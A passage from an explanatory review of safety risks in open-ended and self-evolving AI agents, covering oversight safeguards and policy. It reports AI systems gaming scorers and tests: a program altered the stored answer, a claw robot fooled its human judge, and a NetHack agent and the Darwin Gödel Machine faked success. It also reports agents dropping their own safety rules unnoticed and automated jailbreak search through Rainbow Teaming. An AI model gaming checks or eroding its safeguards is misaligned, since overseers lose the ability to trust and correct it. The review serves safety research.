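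The timing differed in other experiments. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested agents every 20 steps in a simulated household. The success rate of attacks rose sharply near the start and didn't return to its original level for any of the models.

The results on tools are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, the second of which had a hidden security risk, and let them reuse tools they had written for the first. Across eight language models, 65.5 percent of the second attempts were unsafe. But the researchers report no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the figure may reflect how often these models write insecure code in general.

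*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) compared agents that learn reusable skills with agents that don't. It tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same language model. Every combination stored unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 went on to cause harm in a new session, or 14 according to a second judge. Agents that didn't learn caused almost no harm. Learning also made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a developer who looked only at usefulness could miss the harm. However, the agents' experience included malicious tasks, so the experiment mainly shows that the effects of bad experience can outlast the original session. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that attacks succeeded much less often after researchers removed a memory they had designed to mislead.

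Most of these agents solved tasks that other people had set, and some only read a few notes. They became less safe without having to keep producing new things. The experiments are good evidence that a safety test can go out of date when an agent changes, which applies to open-ended systems and to many others.

### Would any capable agent have done the same?

Systems with fixed objectives have failed in very similar ways. FunSearch looks for programs that solve a mathematical problem chosen by people. It sometimes produced programs that interfered with the scoring, and one altered the stored answer that the scorer used for comparison. Dharna and colleagues also describe a model that was learning to handle objects with a claw while a person judged its attempts on a screen. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't.

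Dharna and colleagues conclude that this kind of failure is "not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". The cases support that conclusion, but anecdotes can't show that all methods fail equally often. Open-ended search might well find more loopholes because it explores more widely. One of their cases, in which an agent played the dungeon game NetHack, is weak evidence for this. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it received additional rewards for what a language model rated as progress. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, an unusually high rate.

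The researchers looked at the agent's games and found that it never left the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change their appearance at random until one next to it looked like the Oracle. The scoring program counted this as success. Earlier agents had not found the trick, and the researchers suspect that the extra rewards led this one to explore more of the game. This is plausible but untested, and the goal in NetHack was fixed. Nobody appears to have measured how often open-ended and goal-directed searches exploit the same flawed test when they use the same model and amount of computing.

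### Predicted harms that have not appeared

None of these accounts describes an open-ended system whose discovery hurt people, or a self-modifying agent that escaped human control, resisted shutdown or improved itself at a runaway pace. Nor did anyone lose track of a system because its products became too novel to understand. People could explain every important case of gaming once they examined it. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, apart from the gamed score.

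This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access, and most of the other searches could affect little beyond a simulation or an archive. More importantly, nobody has yet shown that a system can keep producing novelty, so the harms people expect from that have had little chance to occur.

Sheth and colleagues cite other people's reports of incidents with OpenClaw as early signs of the dangers they predict. The reports don't show that OpenClaw is open-ended in the formal sense. Of the predicted dangers, drift away from safe behaviour has the most experimental support, but that support comes from tests with harmful requests and simulated customers, not from cases in which agents injured anyone.

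## Can an open-ended system be guided without ending its novelty?

Hughes and colleagues describe directing an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended as an open problem. The problem affects usefulness as well as safety, since an unguided search through all of mathematics or all proteins may spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless molecules. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between freedom and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share every finding, including those that would help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share with one another, which would probably slow progress a great deal.

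Researchers have proposed several positions in between. Nobody has yet shown that a system stays open-ended, so most of the evidence comes from simpler systems that change themselves to score higher on a fixed measure.

### Eight safeguards in one loop

Suppose a company evolves programs that free up disk space. In each round, its system does the following:

1. It picks a program from the archive.
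2. A language model writes a changed version.
3. A model of interestingness judges whether the new version is worth pursuing.
4. The system runs the new version on a simulated computer.
5. If the program works, the system stores it in the archive.

In this invented example, the company occasionally installs an archived program on its real computers. The program could delete files that someone still needs. The table shows where each safeguard would act and a failure it could miss.

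| Safeguard | Where it acts | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| People choose which programs continue | Step 1 | A harmful line in a program too long to read closely |
| A safety criterion | Step 3 | A program that looks harmless but empties a shared folder |
| Staying close to known safe programs | Step 2 | A one-word change to the name of the folder |
| A limit on change per round | Step 2 | Fifty small changes that together remove a check |
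| A filter on the archive | Step 5 | The loss of one of two checks while the other still works |
| Isolation | Step 4 | A kind of file that exists only on the real computers |
| An overseer that evolves with the system | Steps 4 and 5 | Damage that the overseer no longer looks for |
| Repeated evaluation | Every hundred rounds, say | Harm between two tests, or harm that no test covers |

### Human choice and safety criteria

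Picbreeder suggests that human choice need not reduce novelty, since its visitors produced a more varied archive than random choice did. But human review is slow. A person who spent one minute on each of the 512 altered terrains in a POET batch would need more than eight hours. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest screening everything with automatic monitors that use little compute and passing doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. People would save time only by not reviewing what the monitors clear, so they would never see harmful artifacts that the monitors failed to recognise.

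Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying which kinds of human input have the most effect, and training a model of human preferences to guide the search when people are unavailable. They cite an earlier experiment in which human input made novelty search more efficient. They leave it to later studies to determine whether human input also makes the results safer. A preference model would have the same weakness as OMNI's model of interestingness, because a search could learn to produce things that only seem good.

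Developers could also add safety to the conditions a new artifact must meet. The model of interestingness could reject dangerous tasks as well as boring ones, or a minimal criterion could exclude unsafe behaviour. Sheth and colleagues suggest such a criterion but report no experiment.

POET shows how a badly chosen criterion could remove a stepping stone without making anyone safer. A rule against falling would probably have removed the walker that stumbled over stumps until it learned to jump, even though falling in a simulation harms nobody.

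Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark called selective discovery, which could measure how much novelty is lost when some behaviours are forbidden. A novelty search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever running a robot that crashes into a wall. In a harder version based on MAP-Elites, the search would have to find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever finding any for a list of forbidden ones. The search would have to predict whether a candidate is dangerous from similar candidates before testing it, because the test itself might do the damage. Researchers could then compare the number of new behaviours found with and without the ban.

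### Staying close to what is safe

Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration within a distance $\epsilon$ of known safe behaviour. How much this limits novelty depends on whether the set of safe examples can grow. If the set is fixed, the search has limited room and will eventually find only minor variations. If every new artifact that passes a safety check joins the set, the search can go on indefinitely, but a hundred steps of length $\epsilon$ can take it as far as $100\epsilon$ from where it started. Safety then depends on the check, because the distance limit only ensures that each new artifact resembles one that has already passed.

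A limit on the change between successive artifacts, which Sheth and colleagues call a complexity or novelty budget, works similarly. It slows novelty without necessarily ending it, since even tiny increases in prediction error satisfy the Hughes definition. Hughes and colleagues even credit POET's small mutations with making it learnable, because a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features. With programs, however, the effect of a change is hard to predict from its size. The Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score, for example, came from a single modification.

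Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested a limit on the model's internals instead of its behaviour. They trained three small language models for 500 steps, using Absolute Zero and another method, both of which have models learn from problems they generate. Without any safeguard, the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 96 to 99 percent before training to about 70 to 75 percent after it.

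Liu and colleagues' remedy starts by identifying the features (patterns of activity inside the network) that contribute most to refusals. These make up less than 2 percent of all features. Training then maximises

$$\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\text{shift},$$

where the shift measures how far the activity of these features has moved from that in the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving it. The other features can change freely. Liu and colleagues report that this preserved safety better than a reward for safe answers, with little loss of capability. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that if the shift is at most $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. To halve this bound, a developer would have to cut the shift to a quarter.

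The penalty is not a strict limit, because a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh it. The method also identifies the features only once, in the original model, so it protects refusals that the model already makes. A new kind of danger might not activate those features. It is unclear how much the method reduces novelty, because the experiments measure capability by accuracy on benchmarks.

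### What a filter on the archive can miss

A filter stores a new version only if it passes a test. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied ten such filters in 411 runs of agents that edit their own instructions. In one setting, the agent's notes contain several people's logins, and four written rules tell it not to use the wrong logins. Two of these rules are each enough on their own to prevent nearly all misuse.

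So and colleagues measure how much protection is left by counting how many rules can disappear before harm becomes common. If $T$ is the set of rules in force and $h(T')$ is the rate of harm when only the rules in $T'$ remain, the margin is

$$m(T)=\min\{|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>0.05\}.$$

With both strong rules in place, the margin is 2. Deleting one rule reduces the margin to 1, but the agent behaves almost exactly as before because the other rule still works, so a test of its behaviour can't detect the loss.

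In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one rule in each of eight generations and recorded whether the filter allowed it. Five of six runs lost their protection when the filter accepted any version that solved more of 40 tasks than its predecessor, but none of six did when it required a statistically significant improvement. However, the stricter filter accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the lenient one. An open-ended search with such a strict filter would lose many of the intermediate versions that later discoveries build on.

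Strictness also stops helping when a safeguard really does lower task success. In a second setting, where agents clean up old data, the researchers made one rule reduce the success rate by 15 percentage points. With the strict filter, all six agents stayed safe when each test used 20 tasks, but none did when each used 40. A larger test can detect a smaller improvement, and deleting the rule did improve task success.

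Checking for harm did not solve the problem either. In one run, a filter that checked every harm-related task in its sample accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5 percent of runs with its usual language model, but in 57.5 percent with a weaker one.

Two remedies preserved the margin. The first freezes the safety rules, which leaves the other instructions free to change but prevents the system from improving its own safeguards. The second removes each remaining rule in turn and checks that the agent stays safe, which allows the rules to change but requires many more tests. Freezing the labelled safety rules may not be enough. In a separate experiment, an established optimiser kept every safety rule word for word, yet with a weaker model, two of its three final agents misused login details.

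These runs kept only the latest accepted version, so they don't show what would happen with an archive. An archive would preserve older agents with all their rules, but the search could still build on agents that had lost rules.

### Isolation

Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagents in a sandbox and published logs of every prompt, tool call, output, code change and failure. The agents had no access to the final test tasks, so they could not learn the answers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this did not rule out gaming the score used during the search. They warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes may become impractical as the systems grow more capable.

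Isolation reduces novelty when the system needs evidence from outside. A program that designs drugs can't find out from its own simulation whether the simulation is right. Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting actions with serious consequences while oversight improves. For example, people could run the laboratory experiments themselves. The system would still get evidence, but its search could go no faster than the laboratory work.

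Agents developed in an isolated system can also fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing for this with a second simulation. Researchers could change some of the physical constants in POET's world, or rebuild its obstacle courses in more realistic software, and see which walkers still get through. This would be much cheaper than building physical robots and courses, though it can't reproduce everything that might go wrong in the real world.

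### Using open-ended search to find failures

The same methods can make other AI systems safer. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for requests that draw unsafe answers from a language model. It stores them in a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each round, a language model adapts a stored request to fit another cell. The target model answers the new request, and a third model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current request. The cell keeps whichever request drew the less safe answer.

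After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the requests in the archive succeeded against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98 percent succeeded against two other models. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A version that ignored the stored requests did worse, and so did one that adapted requests only within their own cells. These comparisons are good evidence that stepping stones help, because they test searches with and without them instead of only tracing the steps that led to a success.

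The experiment also measured a trade-off between success and variety. Rainbow Teaming discards a new request if it is too similar to the one it came from. Without this rule, success rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the archive filled up with similar requests. Their overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

Samvelyan and colleagues then retrained one Llama model to refuse requests from 12 archives and tested it on 300 requests from three others. The success rate of these requests fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent, and the model's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed. However, the same method had produced both the training and test requests. When the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the requests in the resulting archive succeeded. That is still a large improvement, and it is a better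 estimate than 0.3 percent of how the model would fare against someone who keeps trying.

Rainbow Teaming searches only the ten risk categories that people put on its grid, so it can't discover a kind of risk outside them. Later research in this direction includes *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which aims to generate varied attackers.

### Overseers that evolve with the system

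Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and retraining would make a model even more robust. Sheth and colleagues want to apply the same idea to open-ended systems. Their overseer would keep learning as the system changes, and might itself be open-ended.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the overseer could lose variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, one language model learns to attack a smaller one, which trains on the successful attacks over successive rounds. The study compares the variety of these attacks with the variety of those the attacker produced before training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that updating the defender delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it, and that the versions it compared had converged by iteration 24. It also cites an earlier study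 in which training attackers and defenders together produced diverse attacks, so narrowing may depend on the method.

Neither study involved an open-ended system. Still, if an overseer narrowed in the same way, it would keep looking for a few familiar failures while the main system developed new ones. An archive like Rainbow Teaming's might help because it pushes the search to cover every category. Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility that two systems, each open-ended in isolation, could interact so that neither stays open-ended. People would still need a way to check the overseer.

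### Testing more than once

Repeatedly evaluating an open-ended system does not reduce its novelty unless someone acts on the results. Evaluation takes computing time, and how much it reveals depends on which earlier version each generation is compared with. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1 percent of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations, it has lost about 40 percent, since $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$. An inspector who compared each generation with the previous one would see a loss of only 1 percent each time. If she compared each generation with the original and set the limit at a 10 percent loss, she would stop the system at generation 11.

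This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and real losses may be less steady. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and later levelled off. Testing only at the end would have missed the period when stopping would have helped most.

A weak test can still miss harm when it is repeated. When So and colleagues deleted a rule while another still protected the agent, new harm appeared in about 1.6 percent of cases, so a check of four cases would catch it only about 6 percent of the time. Sheth and colleagues recommend using benchmarks that change with the system and trying to provoke failures in the whole process instead of in one finished model. But if the test changes every time, a better score may only mean that the test got easier, so inspectors would also need a fixed set of questions.

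### When people can't keep up

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can direct an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand its artifacts, and that a system people can't learn from is no longer open-ended for them. They therefore include the ability to "bring human observers along" among the minimum specifications for a system worth building, and say it should also draw attention to artifacts that are unexpected and possibly important.

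This makes learnability a safety requirement that a company could test. It could show reviewers more of the system's past artifacts, check whether their predictions of later artifacts improve, and pause the system when the predictions stop improving. But passing this test would not be enough. In the disk-space example, reviewers might get better at predicting how the programs work without getting better at predicting which files the programs delete, so the company would also have to test how well reviewers predict the harm.

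Suppose the system adds 100 programs a day and the reviewers can understand ten. After 30 days, 2,700 programs are unreviewed. The company could slow the system down to ten programs a day, which would keep it open-ended but give up most of its speed. It could have reviewers check only a sample and risk missing a dangerous program. Or it could have an AI explain the programs, but then the reviewers would partly be judging the explanations, which might leave out something important.

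More time would not always help, because people forget. Hughes and colleagues point out that human technology stays open-ended for humans only because we compress knowledge into a form our collective memory can hold. A good textbook, for example, can replace hundreds of papers. A system that also produced clear summaries of its discoveries might remain learnable for longer.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest automating interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and building systems whose goal is to teach people. They admit that explanations would have to keep pace with the system, which is very demanding. Ecoffet and colleagues add that an open-ended search may invent new kinds of network, while existing interpretability methods often suit particular kinds and need manual analysis. They recommend testing these methods on agents from current open-ended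 searches.

If people insist on understanding everything a system produces, they give up any useful discovery they can't understand. That seems unnecessary for a system that invents game levels but reasonable for one that designs viruses.

### How much can incentives control?

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to test how far a search can be steered. Researchers would specify an exact goal for a simulated world, such as agents that cooperate, then train a controller to choose incentives that make the search produce such agents. If the controller failed even with an exact goal, researchers would have little reason to expect better results with a vague one like "beneficial intelligence". The experiment would not help anyone put such a vague goal into code.

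Ecoffet and colleagues also recommend studying how human institutions manage innovation. For example, security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and scientists developing defences against biological weapons have to decide which research to do and what to publish. These examples may help people design open-ended systems, though Ecoffet and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well their lessons would carry over to software.

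### What governments, companies and funders could do

Sheth and colleagues ask funders to encourage and pay for safety research within open-endedness, and governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They want companies that deploy such systems to test their oversight and to assess catastrophic risks with outside experts. They also think the public should have a say, because the systems are both expensive and risky.

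They don't specify when a system is capable enough to need an audit. A law could not simply refer to open-endedness, because the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. It might be more practical to require an audit when a system can change its own code, training or tasks after its last safety test. This would also cover self-modifying systems with fixed objectives, which have shown most of the documented drift.

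Sheth and colleagues believe existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be sufficient, since most assume structured tasks and fixed objectives. They discuss frameworks in general and do not examine the terms of particular laws or company policies. Whether a policy is adequate would depend largely on whether it requires new tests when a system changes or only one test before release.

They also respond to three objections. One is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a freer setting, and that groups can also amplify failures. This is a fair reply, and agents can also cooperate to do harm.

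Another objection is that open-ended methods make AI more robust, as Rainbow Teaming did. Those who warn about the risks accept this but argue that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. That is possible, but the risk depends on how the methods are used. A search that only produces a list of test questions needs less oversight than one that installs its own programs, although someone could misuse the list.

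The remaining objection is that safety rules may be impossible to enforce, or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that finding risks early could prevent excessive regulation later. But they also say in the same paper that the risks must be addressed "before further development", which, taken literally, would be a broad constraint. In the title, they ask only that safety come before deployment, which is easier to defend because researchers can't test safeguards for open-ended systems without building some of those systems.

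Hughes and colleagues prefer to develop safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. They also expect that governments will have to adapt quickly after new artifacts appear. If a government acts too early, it may know too little to write a good rule, but if it waits, people may already depend on the artifact.
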